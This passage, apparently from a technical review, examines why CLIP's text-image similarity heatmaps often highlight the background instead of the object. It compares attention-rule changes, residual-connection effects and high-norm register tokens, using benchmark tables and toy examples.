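Raw attention and rollout don't depend on the prompt, because CLIP's image encoder computes its attention weights from the picture alone. The bi-modal method, which Zhao and colleagues call GAME and Chen and colleagues call HilaCAM, uses gradients that depend on the prompt, but it multiplies them by those same attention weights. If the class token gives 0.5 of its attention to a patch of sky and 0.001 to a patch of horse, the gradient on the horse has to be 500 times larger for the two products to be equal. As a result, maps for different prompts tend to look alike. Li and colleagues noted in 2022 that the method has trouble with pictures that contain several categories and highlights only parts of objects. The mSC doesn't detect the similarity between maps well, because a method that highlights the horse for both "horse" and "grass" still gets a positive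 score on "horse".

Zhao and colleagues found that the softmax weights in CLIP are extremely sparse, meaning that a few patches get almost all the attention. The softmax function exaggerates differences. Dot products of 10, 7 and 6 become weights of about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. In Grad-ECLIP, they replaced it with a plain rescaling to the range from 0 to 1, which turns the same numbers into 1, 0.25 and 0. Their map is

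$$H_j = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k w_k\,\lambda_j\,v_{jk}\Big), \qquad w_k = \frac{\partial s}{\partial o_k}$$

Here $o$ is what the class token collects in the last attention step, $v_j$ is the value vector of patch $j$, and $\lambda_j$ is the rescaled weight. The method takes the gradient at the class token, where it isn't zero, and its features are the values that the class token draws on. When Zhao and colleagues replaced $\lambda_j$ with the original softmax weights, the heatmap looked like the raw attention map.

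The heatmaps were scored with two tests on ViT-B/16. The pointing game uses 12,419 ImageNet pictures with outlined objects and counts how often the hottest point of the map lies on the object. The deletion and insertion test uses 50,000 ImageNet pictures. It removes pixels hottest first, half a percent at a time for 100 steps, and records CLIP's classification accuracy at each step. Then it starts from an empty picture and adds pixels in the same order. The last column is the average accuracy during insertion minus the average during deletion, and higher is better.

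| Method | Hottest point on object (%) | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 12.19 | −0.134 |
| Rollout | 13.75 | −0.128 |
| Grad-CAM | 18.45 | −0.074 |
| Bi-modal attention | 47.06 | 0.025 |
| Grad-ECLIP without $\lambda_j$ | 83.56 | 0.118 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 88.99 | 0.137 |

The hottest point of the raw attention map lies on the object in only 12% of pictures. Judging by overlap scores, objects in ImageNet-S50 seem to cover about 28% of the picture. If objects are of similar size in the larger set behind the 12% figure, a random point would land on the object more often than the hottest point does. Raw attention thus has its own fault, a few very bright patches that are mostly off the object and the same for every prompt. These patches resemble the similarity map's noisy spots more than its inversion.

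Grad-ECLIP's derivation approximates the final projection steps as linear. Zhao and colleagues also ran the attention layer being explained with one head instead of CLIP's usual twelve, so the 89% hit rate comes from a slightly altered network. With all twelve heads, the maps highlighted more of the object's surroundings. Without any spatial weights, the maps still hit the object 84% of the time, so most of the improvement over Grad-CAM comes from using the value vectors and the class token's gradient.

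### Does an inverted map mean that CLIP used the background?

The zero gradient means the plain similarity map doesn't show which parts of the image the model used, although people often read heatmaps that way. Zhao and colleagues similarly object that similarity maps in general come only from a forward pass, so the features they highlight may not contribute to the prediction.

Grad-CAM uses vectors that do affect the score, so that explanation doesn't apply to it. But on ViT-B/16 it is negative where relevance propagation is positive. Both methods explain the same score from the same calculation, so at least one of them is wrong. A heatmap alone, whether inverted or positive, therefore can't show whether CLIP decided from the background or the object. To find out, one has to change the image and see how the score changes.

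The deletion and insertion test measures how well a heatmap identifies the pixels CLIP needs. Removing the pixels that Grad-ECLIP marks as hot left an average accuracy of 0.246, while removing those that Grad-CAM marks as hot left 0.342, so the maps that find the object were the better guide. The negative scores in the table are useful only for ranking the methods. Deletion always leaves at least half of the picture visible and insertion never shows more than half, so even a random order of pixels should score below zero. Zhao and colleagues didn't test the plain similarity map, and Grad-CAM is the closest method to it that they did test.

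Zawish and Davy (2026), in *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP*, tested the similarity map more directly. They kept the half of the patches that matched the text best, encoded the picture again from those alone and measured classification on eight datasets. Average accuracy fell from 79.9% to 59.1%, though it should have fallen only slightly if CLIP relied on the best-matching patches. Choosing half of the patches by attention lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, but that method had an easier task because it drops patches partway through the network, after they have exchanged information. The large drop agrees with Lee and Choi's finding that the patches worth keeping are often those that match the text worst.

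Some background highlights may still reflect real use of context. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, tested this by grouping a picture's patches into clusters with similar vectors, blocking attention to one cluster at a time in every layer, and measuring how far the cosine with the text fell. In one picture, CLIP correctly identified a water ouzel, a bird that lives along streams, from the surrounding water. Among ViT-B/16's wrong answers, the background was responsible for 9.1% on ImageNet and 6.7% on CounterAnimals, a collection of animal photos meant to expose reliance on backgrounds. When Agarwal and colleagues used an image editor to put objects into 20 different backgrounds, the share rose to 15.6%, and to 33.9% when they also changed the objects' scale. These figures cover only wrong answers, so they don't measure how often CLIP uses the background overall.

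Zawish and Davy link the two readings. They report that background patches match the text better than the object does on Waterbirds and UrbanCars, where the background tends to go with the kind of bird or car. On CelebA, a set of portraits, the face matches better. They propose that a background which regularly appears with a category in web captions moves closer to that category's text vector. Their measurement can't confirm this, because the method has no true object outlines. On datasets where they expected a misleading background, they defined the object as the cluster that matches the text worse, and they reversed the rule for CelebA. The inversion is therefore partly a result of how they defined the object.

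The effect of blacking out everything outside the chosen cluster doesn't follow from the definition in the same way. Zawish and Davy blacked out that area, dropped half of the patches, and measured accuracy in the worst-performing combination of category and context. Relative to the original, accuracy rose by 25.6% on Waterbirds and 82.5% on UrbanCars, so the background probably misled CLIP in these pictures. It fell by 39.7% on MetaShifts, which shows its objects in 11 kinds of context, and by 70.0% on ImageNet-9, a set with swapped backgrounds. There the background may have been helping, or the rule may have selected the wrong cluster and blacked out the object.

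## Does the last attention layer cause the inversion?

Changing the picture tests what CLIP relies on. To find where the inversion arises, several groups changed the network instead, mostly its last transformer block. CLIP's own score doesn't use the patch tokens that this block outputs, so researchers can alter them without changing how the model classifies.

Li and colleagues (2023) make the most direct claim about the last attention layer, attributing the inversion to the two learned matrices that produce its queries and keys. In their account, these matrices link patches to regions with a different meaning, so a patch on the horse collects much of its content from the field. Their modified network, CLIP Surgery, replaces query-key attention with a rule that uses neither matrix, and its heatmaps highlight the object instead of the background.

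### How attention could turn a map around

Take a picture of three patches, one on the horse, one on grass and one on sky, with the prompt "horse". Suppose the horse patch's value vector matches the prompt at 0.30 and the other two value vectors match it at 0.10. Since the match with a text is a dot product, averaging the value vectors with the attention weights averages their matches in the same way, if we ignore normalisation and the rest of the block. A patch that gives the horse patch a weight of $w$ therefore ends up with

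$$0.30\,w + 0.10\,(1-w) = 0.10 + 0.20\,w$$

How bright a patch looks depends only on how much of its attention goes to the horse. The weights below are invented. The query-key half follows Li and colleagues' description of CLIP's last layer, and the value-value half follows their replacement rule:

$$\mathrm{Attn}_{vv} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{VV^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

| Rule | Patch | Weight on horse | Weight on grass | Weight on sky | Output's match with "horse" |
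|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query-key | Horse | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| Query-key | Grass | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.22 |
| Query-key | Sky | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.20 |
| Value-value | Horse | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.26 |
| Value-value | Grass | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| Value-value | Sky | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.12 |

After rescaling, the query-key map has the horse at 0, the grass at 1 and the sky at 0.8, a contrast of −90%. The value-value map has the horse at 1 and the other two at 0. Both maps use the same value vectors and differ only in how they mix them.

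The value-value rule tends to give each patch a high weight on itself and on patches with similar values, because a vector's dot product with itself is larger than its dot product with any other vector of the same length. The query-key rule does not have this property.

In the example, if the horse patch's output came entirely from the field, its match would fall to 0.10, level with the grass but not below it. For the grass to appear brighter, its output has to contain more horse than the horse patch's output does. So if the value vectors themselves are correct, an inversion needs something close to a swap, in which the horse patch attends to the field and the field attends to the horse. Li and colleagues' explanation mostly concerns the horse attending to the field.

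Their visual evidence is a set of last-layer attention maps showing where the highest-scoring patch in each example picture attends. Under the query-key rule, much of its attention goes to regions of the opposite kind, and under the value-value rule it stays on nearby patches of the same kind. They also compared the share of attention that falls on the object, but published the comparison only as a plot, without the numerical values. The maps cover one patch in each of a few pictures, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't show how often it occurs. The case therefore rests mainly on what happened when they changed the rule.

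### Replacing the rule

Li and colleagues ran this experiment on PASCAL Context with ViT-B/16. The values below are mSC in percent.

| Change to the network | mSC |
|---|---|
| None | −16.73 |
| Value-value rule in the last layer only | 29.13 |
| Value-value rule in several layers, one path | −7.73 |
| Value-value rule in several layers, separate path | 32.30 |
| Separate path, feed-forward outputs only | −4.28 |
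| Separate path, attention outputs only | 34.32 |

The second row is the clearest test because the same tokens enter the last block with and without the change, so the first eleven blocks cannot explain the 46-point difference. Those tokens still contained enough information to tell the object from its surroundings, but the last block's normal calculation made the contrast negative.

In the third row, applying the same rule in more layers makes the map worse. According to Li and colleagues, this happens because each changed layer gives the next one inputs it wasn't trained on, and the deviation grows from layer to layer until the network breaks down. We therefore can't tell from the negative score whether query-key attention in the earlier layers is harmful.

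They solved the problem with a second path. The original network runs unchanged from the first block to the last. From block $d$ on, a copy of each attention layer takes the same unaltered input $x_i$ but applies the value-value rule, and a separate running total collects the outputs:

$$\hat{x}_{d+1} = A_{vv}(x_d) + x_d, \qquad \hat{x}_{i+1} = A_{vv}(x_i) + \hat{x}_i \quad (i > d)$$

The heatmap comes from the running total $\hat{x}$, while CLIP's own score still comes from the original path. The starting block $d$ is set to 7, but the choice hardly matters, because mSC on COCO varied by only 0.42 points for starting blocks between 1 and 10. Most of the effect comes from the last layer. Changing it alone adds about 46 points, compared with 51 for the best version of the whole method.

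The exact sizes are uncertain because the best row, 34.32, equals the score that Li and colleagues report elsewhere for the full method, which also subtracts the part of each patch's score that all prompts share. Without that subtraction, the modified architecture scores 31.15, so the rows of the experiment may include a gain of about 3 points unrelated to attention. Taking 3 points off 29.13 still leaves a clearly positive score.

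The full method also gave positive contrasts for all five OpenAI models tested, including the two ResNets, on all four image collections. The query-key explanation can apply to the ResNets because their attention pooling layer also uses queries and keys.

### Using the value vectors without mixing

The value-value rule removes the query-key links and adds a new kind of mixing that averages patches with similar values. Zhou, Loy and Dai (2021), in *Extract Free Dense Labels from CLIP*, had already tried removing the links without adding the new mixing. Their model, MaskCLIP, drops queries and keys from the last attention layer and sends each patch's value vector through the layer's output matrix separately, so a patch receives no information from other patches in that layer.

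For CLIP's ResNets, the idea has a neat algebraic justification. Let $v_i$ be the value of grid cell $i$, $a_i$ its softmax weight for the pooled query, and $\mathcal{F}$ the linear layer that follows. The image vector is

$$\mathcal{F}\Big(\sum_i a_i v_i\Big) = \sum_i a_i\,\mathcal{F}(v_i)$$

The order of summing and projecting doesn't matter, because $\mathcal{F}$ is linear. CLIP's image vector is therefore a weighted average of the vectors $\mathcal{F}(v_i)$, one per cell, which are the vectors MaskCLIP compares with the text. In a vision transformer this relation is less exact, because the last block also adds the incoming class token and applies an MLP.

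Zhou and colleagues attribute the failure of the ordinary patch outputs to the queries. CLIP's training used only the pooled query, so nothing in training made a patch's own query useful. Their change more than doubled segmentation mIoU for both network types without retraining. On PASCAL Context, mIoU rose from 8.3 to 18.5 for ResNet-50 and from 9.0 to 21.7 for ViT-B/16. On COCO-Stuff, a version of COCO with labels for regions such as grass and sky, it rose from 4.6 to 10.2 for ResNet-50 and from 4.3 to 12.5 for ViT-B/16.

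They also tried adding mixing back in with key smoothing, which replaces each patch's prediction with a sum over all patches' predictions, weighted by the cosine between their key vectors. For ViT-B/16 on PASCAL Context, this raised the mIoU from 21.7 to 23.9, a small gain compared with the 12.7 points from dropping the query-key links. The smoothed maps were much less noisy, but a few categories tended to dominate them. In one failure case, every pixel was labeled "horse".

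*Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* (2026) still uses MaskCLIP's setup as a reference configuration, which it describes as removing the final block's query-key mixing and keeping only the value path.

None of these segmentation scores measures inversion directly. The closest example in the segmentation papers is in *SCLIP* (Wang, Mei and Yuille, 2023), which tested CLIP on a picture of flamingos with ten candidate categories, including flamingo, water and land, and distractors such as sky and building. CLIP identified the categories that were present but put them in the wrong places. It labelled the flamingo as water, and the water and land as flamingo, which is the full swap that the three-patch example requires.

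### Which links are wrong?

Wang and colleagues give a different diagnosis from Li and colleagues. They displayed the last layer's attention from four points in each picture and found that the four maps often look alike. Each patch attends to a wide range of positions, and these are roughly the same for every patch. They call the resulting features "spatial-invariant", meaning that the features change little from place to place.

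This diagnosis doesn't fully explain the paper's flamingo example. If all three patches in the example above gave the horse the same weight, say 0.4, all three outputs would match "horse" at 0.18 and the map would be flat. Rescaling would stretch any tiny remaining differences, which could produce any pattern, but the object would have no reason to end up cold more often than hot. A systematic inversion requires background patches to give the object more weight than the object's own patches do.

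The experiments replaced the weights of the last layer in many ways and left the rest of CLIP unchanged, so they are more informative here than the attention maps. The table gives mIoU in percent for ViT-B/16, on VOC with a background category and on COCO-Stuff.

| Attention weights in the last layer | VOC | COCO-Stuff |
|---|---|---|
| Original query-key | 18.8 | 5.7 |
| Query-key, sharpened until one patch gets all the weight | 14.8 | 4.2 |
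| Query-key, only within a window 3 patches wide | 42.9 | 16.0 |
| Query-key, only within a window 7 patches wide | 28.1 | 8.0 |
| Weights borrowed from layer 3 | 43.0 | 16.2 |
| Weights borrowed from layer 7 | 21.9 | 10.1 |
| No mixing (MaskCLIP) | 43.4 | 16.7 |
| Similar with similar, one random matrix | 57.1 | 20.6 |
| Similar with similar, CLIP's query and key matrices | 59.1 | 22.4 |

When each patch copies only from the patch whose key best matches its query, the score falls below that of unmodified CLIP. This supports the idea that query-key attention often links patches to the wrong sources, because sharpening it should help if it were only too diffuse. Limiting attention to a window of nearby patches helps a great deal, though less as the window grows.

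Query-key attention isn't bad in every layer, though. When Wang and colleagues replaced the last layer's attention weights with those of layer 1, 3 or 5, the results were about as good as with no mixing. With the weights of layer 7, much of the gain disappeared. The early layers link a patch mostly to its surroundings, but somewhere in the second half of the network, the layers start to link patches to the wrong places.

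The last two rows use a rule of the same family as value-value attention. Wang and colleagues compare queries with queries and keys with keys, and add the two sets of weights. A randomly initialised matrix does nearly as well as CLIP's own, averaged over five trials. Even comparing the tokens directly, without any matrix, gives 57.5 on VOC. So the success of such rules is little evidence that CLIP's value matrix contains better knowledge of which patches belong together than its query and key matrices do. Almost any rule that mixes similar patches will work. The original layer compares queries with keys, and a repair has to remove this pairing.

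### The residual connection

A transformer block adds its attention output to the tokens that entered it, and this added copy of the input is the residual connection. Lan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ClearCLIP*, blame it for most of the noise in CLIP's segmentation maps. They split the tokens just after the last attention step into two parts,

$$X_{\text{sum}} = X_{\text{res}} + X_{\text{attn}}$$

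and ran segmentation on each part separately, with ViT-B/16 on COCO-Stuff. The sum scored 4.4, the residual part 0.01 and the attention part 11.6. The attention part came from the original query-key rule, so this gain doesn't depend on replacing it. If query-key attention were the only thing wrong with the last block, its output shouldn't do better alone than with the incoming tokens added.

The 0.01 result can be consistent with the earlier conclusion that the tokens entering the last block still distinguish object from background, because the two experiments read those tokens differently. The residual connection passes them straight to the final projection, while the value vectors are computed from them with the last layer's value and output matrices. The tokens contain local information that CLIP's final projection can't pick up directly.

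Lan and colleagues looked for the reason in the size of the values in each layer's token grid. They passed these values through a softmax and computed the entropy, scaled from 0 to 1. The entropy is near 1 when no entry stands out and near 0 when a few large entries dominate. In ViT-B/16, the entropy of the attention output stays near 1 in every layer, while that of the residual part drops close to 0 from the middle layers on. The residual part's largest values in the last layer are nearly 90 times those in earlier layers, and they are in the same few channels for most patches. In DINO, the network trained without captions, the entropy barely changes with depth.

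Large shared channels make patches hard to tell apart by cosine. Two patches with the vectors (90, 1, 0) and (90, 0, 1) differ completely in their second and third channels, but their cosine is 0.9999, so they will score almost the same against any text. This explains why a map might be flat and noisy, but not why the object should score lower than the background. Lan and colleagues study segmentation noise and don't claim to explain the inversion.

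Lan and colleagues' results complicate the interpretation of the value-value experiment. Averaging vectors that point in different directions produces a shorter vector. For example, the average of two perpendicular vectors of length 1 has a length of 0.71. A rule that mixes similar patches should therefore tend to produce a longer attention output, which has more influence relative to the residual part. Lan and colleagues found that the rules with longer attention outputs tended to have higher segmentation scores. They also multiplied the attention output by a factor before adding the residual part, and all the attention rules improved as the factor grew. Some of the benefit of value-value attention may thus come from reducing the relative influence of the residual connection.

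Their experiments roughly separate the two effects. These figures are average mIoU over five segmentation datasets for ViT-B/16, with the last block's residual connection and MLP either kept or removed.

| Rule in the last layer | Both kept | Both removed |
|---|---|---|
| Query-key | 12.6 | 27.6 |
| Query-query | 27.3 | 37.5 |

Changing either the attention rule or the rest of the block alone adds about 15 points, and changing both adds 25. For segmentation with this model, the two therefore contribute about equally to the problem.

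In the larger ViT-L/14, the residual part has a much larger norm, and query-query and key-key attention score even lower than the original query-key rule if the rest of the block is unchanged. MaskCLIP's approach still raises the average from 5.4 to 13.7, but removing the residual connection and the MLP along with the query-key rule raises it to 34.5.

The ResNets provide a check that Lan and colleagues didn't use. As Zhou and colleagues point out, a ResNet's attention pooling is much like a vision transformer's last attention layer but has no residual connection. It also has no MLP, only the linear layer $\mathcal{F}$. Yet the ResNets' maps are inverted about as strongly as the transformers', so a residual connection around the last attention layer can't be responsible for that. The residual connection may add to the problem in transformers, and probably accounts for much of their noise,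 but the part both designs share is the query-key rule.

### The feed-forward network

Li and colleagues also suspected the block's MLP, which these papers call the feed-forward network. For every attention layer and feed-forward network in the model, they computed the cosine between the output at the class token and the texts for the categories in the picture, averaged over VOC 2012. The attention outputs were closer to the final image vector than the feed-forward outputs. The last feed-forward network had a cosine of only 0.1231 with the correct texts, well below the level of wrong labels. The first three were close to the level of wrong labels. Li and colleagues concluded that feed-forward networks push the features towards wrong categories.

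This measurement is weak evidence about heatmaps, because it concerns the class token and a heatmap uses the patches. CLIP's class token includes all these feed-forward outputs and still classifies well. A low cosine also doesn't show a push in the wrong direction. An output favors the correct category if it matches the correct text better than the wrong ones. We can't tell whether it does from a cosine of 0.12 with the correct texts unless we also know its cosine with the wrong ones.

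The ablation gives more direct evidence. A separate path that collects only feed-forward outputs has an mSC of −4.28, and one that collects only attention outputs reaches 34.32. Adding the feed-forward outputs to the attention outputs lowers the score by only 2 points, to 32.30. If the feed-forward outputs were a main source of the inversion, adding them should lower the score far more.

Lan and colleagues' results also support a secondary role for the feed-forward network. With query-query attention in the last layer, removing only the feed-forward network lowered the average mIoU from 27.3 to 25.9. Removing only the residual connection raised it to 33.7, and removing both raised it to 37.5. Lan and colleagues think that without the residual connection, the feed-forward network receives an input so unlike its usual one that its output becomes harmful.

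### How much a repair proves

Getting a better map by replacing the attention rule shows where the fault enters the patch outputs, but not why the layer behaves that way. The value-value rule also helps in a way unrelated to the fault, because averaging similar patches smooths the map and removes isolated spots. This smoothing can increase contrast even if the original map wasn't inverted.

However, smoothing alone shouldn't reverse the sign. Suppose the value vectors in the three-patch example were themselves inverted, with the horse at 0.10 and the grass and sky at 0.30. The value-value weights would then give 0.14 for the horse and 0.28 for the other two, so the map would stay inverted. Averaging similar patches mostly preserves the order of the regions. The jump from −16.73 to 29.13 therefore suggests that the value vectors already had the right order, and that the original block lost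 it through its query-key mixing, its residual connection or both. Measuring the mSC of a map drawn from the unmixed value vectors would test this directly, but Li and colleagues' ablation doesn't include such a map. MaskCLIP's segmentation scores also support this explanation, but they can't establish the sign.

There is also evidence that the trouble starts before the last block. In *Unveiling the Knowledge of CLIP for Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues measured how well the similarity between two patches' key vectors predicts whether the patches belong to the same category. They tested every layer of eight CLIP-type models against human-annotated outlines from COCO-Stuff. The prediction improves with depth at first, then gets worse. In the 24-layer ViT-L models, it is best around layers 8 and 9 and poor in the last layer. This also limits rules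 such as key-key attention when they use last-layer vectors. Liu and colleagues show that such attention maps can still link a patch to unrelated regions.

Liu and colleagues also found a fault in the last layer's value vectors. In a picture dominated by one object, such as a horse, some patches outside the horse are labelled "horse" even when the last layer's query-key attention isn't used. They suspected that attention in earlier deep layers had already spread the object's content into other patches. To test this, they skipped the attention step of one earlier block, kept its feed-forward network, and passed the result through the last layer's value matrix. This reduced the number of wrong "horse" labels. Using earlier blocks made the patches describe their own squares of the image better but match the texts worse, with a marked drop at the fourth block from the end in most models.

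This leak is the second half of the swap. An inversion needs background patches to carry some information about the horse, and the leak is one way they get it. But the leak can't be strong enough to invert the map by itself, at least in a typical picture for ViT-B/16, because the value-value rule in the last layer produced a positive contrast.

Li, Lu and colleagues, in *Target Refocusing via Attention Redistribution for Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation*, locate the change in a 12-layer model more precisely. In layers 1 and 2, a patch attends mainly to related patches. From layer 7 on, a few unrelated tokens receive much of the attention, and they sit in the same positions for different starting patches. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' transplants, where the weights of layer 5 still worked and those of layer 7 largely didn't. It may also explain why Wang and colleagues saw similar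 attention maps, since patches that attend to the same few tokens will have similar maps. Li, Lu and colleagues argue that repairs confined to the last block leave these earlier errors in place. The tokens that attract the attention may be patches that have come to store whole-image information.

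## Do background patches that store whole-image information cause it?

In large vision transformers, some patch tokens stop describing their own squares and instead hold information about the whole picture. These global tokens are often in plain background. In the photograph of the horse, a patch of empty sky whose token describes the entire scene could match "horse" well and appear as a bright spot on a similarity map. Other patches could also match "horse" because global tokens receive much of the attention in later layers, which can spread their content.

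Global tokens stand out by their large norm (vector length), which can be about ten times that of an ordinary patch. The norm alone can't make a patch bright, because the similarity map scales every vector to length 1. Brightness depends only on how closely the vector's direction matches the text's.

### How the tokens came to light

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) begins with the observation that LOST, a method that finds objects without labels by comparing patches with one another, worked well with DINO but poorly with its successor, DINOv2. DINOv2's attention maps had scattered peaks that DINO's lacked. Similar peaks appeared in OpenCLIP and in DeiT-III, a classifier trained on labels.

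The researchers then measured the norms of the output tokens in the largest DINOv2 model. Most lay between 0 and 100, but a clearly separate group, 2.37% of the tokens, exceeded 150. The norms of these tokens diverged from the rest around layer 15 of 40. The high-norm tokens appeared only after a third of the training and only in the three largest of six model sizes.

Darcet and colleagues compared each patch with its four neighbours at the start of the network. The patches that later became high-norm tokens were very similar to their neighbours, as patches of clear sky would be. They were also more often near the edge of the image, where photographs usually show background. Noisy spots in CLIP heatmaps appear in much the same places.

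The number of high-norm tokens depends on the definition. Darcet and colleagues chose their norm cutoff of 150 by eye and warned that it varies between models. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) instead counts the tokens with the top 2% of norms in each model. That makes models easier to compare, but it marks 2% of the tokens even in a model where no token is extreme.

### What the tokens contain

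Darcet and colleagues tested the tokens with linear probes. A probe is a simple model trained to read one kind of information from a frozen vector, so its accuracy shows how much of that information is easy to read from the vector. One probe predicted a patch's position in the image and was right for 41.7% of ordinary patches and 22.8% of high-norm ones. Another reconstructed the patch's pixels, with an error of 18.38 for ordinary patches and 25.23 for high-norm ones.

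For the opposite test, the researchers trained a classifier to predict each picture's category from just one of its tokens. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Token used | ImageNet | Aircraft models | Car models | Bird species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | 86.0 | 87.3 | 91.5 | 91.3 |
| Ordinary patch | 65.8 | 17.1 | 10.8 | 18.6 |
| High-norm patch | 69.0 | 79.1 | 85.2 | 84.9 |

It is hard to tell which car is in a picture from a random ordinary patch, but a high-norm patch works almost as well as the class token. On ImageNet, the high-norm patch is only 3 points more accurate than the ordinary one. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) found a larger gap in a smaller DINOv2 model, where a high-norm token reached 84.5% on ImageNet and a patch from the centre of the picture reached 73.3%.

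All these probes used DINOv2. *Improving Visual Discriminability of CLIP for Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* provides the closest evidence for CLIP. It finds that, with depth, CLIP's abnormal tokens become more like the class token and less like ordinary patches, which fits the idea that they are global tokens. But they are also nearly identical to one another, with cosine similarities above 0.98 across positions, layers and different pictures. A vector that hardly changes between pictures can't carry much information about any one of them. The paper therefore concludes that the tokens act mostly as a constant offset that helps the image vector line up with text.

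The two findings may be compatible. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, found the same contradiction in the largest DINOv2 model, in a version where extra tokens had taken over the role of the high-norm patches. The extra token with the highest norm had an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between pictures, but a few channels with huge values dominated that measure and hid the differences in the other channels. The normalisation before each attention step shrinks the huge values, and the query, key and value matrices can filter them out, so the next layer can still use the part that depends on the picture. None of these studies repeated this analysis on CLIP, but CLIP's abnormal tokens also have a few very large channels.

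### Global tokens in CLIP-type models

Darcet and colleagues found high-norm patch tokens in OpenCLIP at both the B and L sizes, whereas DINOv2 has them only at L and above. Jiang and colleagues traced where they arise in OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16. Across 1,000 ImageNet images, the largest patch norm jumped after the MLP of layer 6, and the class token began to give single patches very high attention only after that. Fewer than ten of that MLP's neurons had consistently large activations on the high-norm patches.

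That timing fits the last section's evidence that CLIP's attention starts to go wrong between layers 5 and 7. The match may be off by one layer, since some papers count layers from 0 and others from 1.

Jiang and colleagues also showed that these neurons, which they call register neurons, determine where the high norms appear. They copied each neuron's highest activation to a chosen patch and set the neuron's activation to zero everywhere else. The high norm and the class token's attention both moved to that patch. Doing the same with randomly selected neurons had almost no effect.

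An experiment on OpenAI's CLIP by Jiang and colleagues shows that when a patch becomes a high-norm token, its own content drops out of the calculation. CLIP often misclassifies an object when someone has written another object's name on it, and in their test this trick succeeded 50.5% of the time. When they moved the high-norm tokens onto the patches with the writing, it succeeded only 7.5% of the time, about the same as when they covered the writing in the picture (7.6%).

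Several groups have described the same tokens under other names. *Explore the Potential of CLIP for Training-Free Open Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (2024) calls them "global patches" and proposes that they make the class token's task easier, since it can use a few summaries instead of all 196 patches. The paper also considers them the main reason CLIP's patches segment badly. *DeCLIP* (2025) calls them "proxy" tokens and finds that patches on the main object also attend to them.

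*DeCLIP* and the 2024 paper treat the tokens as harmful to dense maps. *Perception Encoder* (2025), which introduces a larger CLIP-type model, is less negative about them. The model's attention stays local up to layer 32, and at layer 33 several background tokens abruptly become global. Tracking an object by matching patches works best just before layer 33, but tasks that require understanding the whole scene do well with later layers.

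### Moving the tokens out of the picture

Darcet and colleagues added a few learned vectors, called register tokens, to the input so that the network could store whole-image information outside the image patches. They discarded these tokens at the output. When they trained DINOv2, DeiT-III and OpenCLIP this way, the high norms disappeared from the patches. OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy from text prompts barely changed (59.9% without registers, 60.1% with them).

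Jiang and colleagues got a similar result without any training. They added a token of zeros to a trained model's input and moved the register neurons' activations there. OpenCLIP's accuracy didn't change at either size. When they set the activations to zero instead of moving them, accuracy fell by about 20%, so the network depends on them.

On 4,276 ImageNet pictures with outlined objects, the overlap between OpenCLIP's class-token attention and the object rose from 34.7 to 40.0, although the share of correctly labelled pixels fell from 76.0% to 74.2%. The improvement in overlap shows that global tokens explain much of the noise in raw attention. But these maps don't use a prompt, so the result isn't direct evidence about a map for the word "horse".

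Object discovery with LOST comes closer to testing the patch vectors. The table gives the percentage of VOC 2007 pictures in which LOST's box matches an object.

| Model | Kind of register | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | trained | 35.3 | 55.4 |
| DeiT-III | trained | 11.7 | 27.1 |
| OpenCLIP | trained | 38.8 | 37.1 |
| DINOv2 | added after training | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| OpenCLIP | added after training | 30.8 | 30.9 |

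Registers helped the other two models a lot but did not help OpenCLIP. To find out why, Darcet and colleagues examined the vectors that LOST had used, which for OpenCLIP were the values from the attention layer. Maps made from its keys and queries had bright background spots, but maps made from its values were clean even without registers. The value matrix apparently filters out whatever makes the tokens at those spots extreme.

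This may partly explain why CLIP heatmaps drawn from value vectors look much cleaner than the plain similarity map. It also suggests that the extreme part of a global token doesn't reach other patches through the last attention layer. But the residual connection copies the token unfiltered, which fits Lan and colleagues' finding that this connection carries most of the noise.

### Repairing the tokens in place

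Other groups overwrote the global tokens in place. In *Self-Calibrated CLIP for Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Segmentation*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024) used a standard outlier detector to pick ten patches per picture, about 5% of the sequence, just before the last layer. They replaced each with the average of its neighbours. Plain ViT-B/16 scores 20.8 mIoU on VOC with a background category. Changing the last layer's attention rule and removing its residual connection and MLP raised this to 58.2, and repairing the ten tokens added only 2.1 points.

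*Improving Visual Discriminability of CLIP* reports a gain of the same order, from 27.5 to 28.0 on average over four datasets.

The repair may be more important than it looks, because it was added after the last layer had been changed. That change had already replaced the query-key links that lead patches to global tokens, and removed the connection that copies those tokens to the output. Making the repair first, in an otherwise unmodified CLIP, might produce a larger gain, but neither paper reports that test.

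The repair results support the view that a global token has lost its local content. Li, Lu and colleagues found that blocking the distracting tokens or clamping their values made segmentation worse, while replacing them with the mean or median of the surrounding patches made it better. Bai and colleagues found that replacing them with an average over all normal patches was also worse than no repair. Repairing earlier layers did serious damage, and the VOC score fell from 58.2 to 8.1 when Bai and colleagues started at layer 9 instead of the last layer.

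### Registers and Point-in-Box

Shi and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against global tokens as the general cause. In OpenCLIP's transformer, registers removed the high norms, but Point-in-Box, the share of pictures whose best-matching patch lies inside the object's box, fell from 39.8 to 37.6. In a transformer trained on labels, it fell from 42.7 to 41.5. DINO's transformer has no high-norm tokens, yet it scores far below its ResNet counterpart.

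Point-in-Box should be especially sensitive to global tokens, because it compares patches with the class token, and global tokens resemble the class token more than other patches do. If global tokens caused the best match to lie in the background, removing them should have clearly raised the score.

The drop may mean little because, as Jiang and colleagues point out about DINOv2, a model with trained registers is a separate training run, and two runs can differ by a point or two for unrelated reasons. More importantly, the score didn't rise, even though it was 14 points behind the OpenCLIP ResNet. But the score uses no text, so it doesn't show how a text heatmap would change.

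### Registers can separate the image vector from the patches
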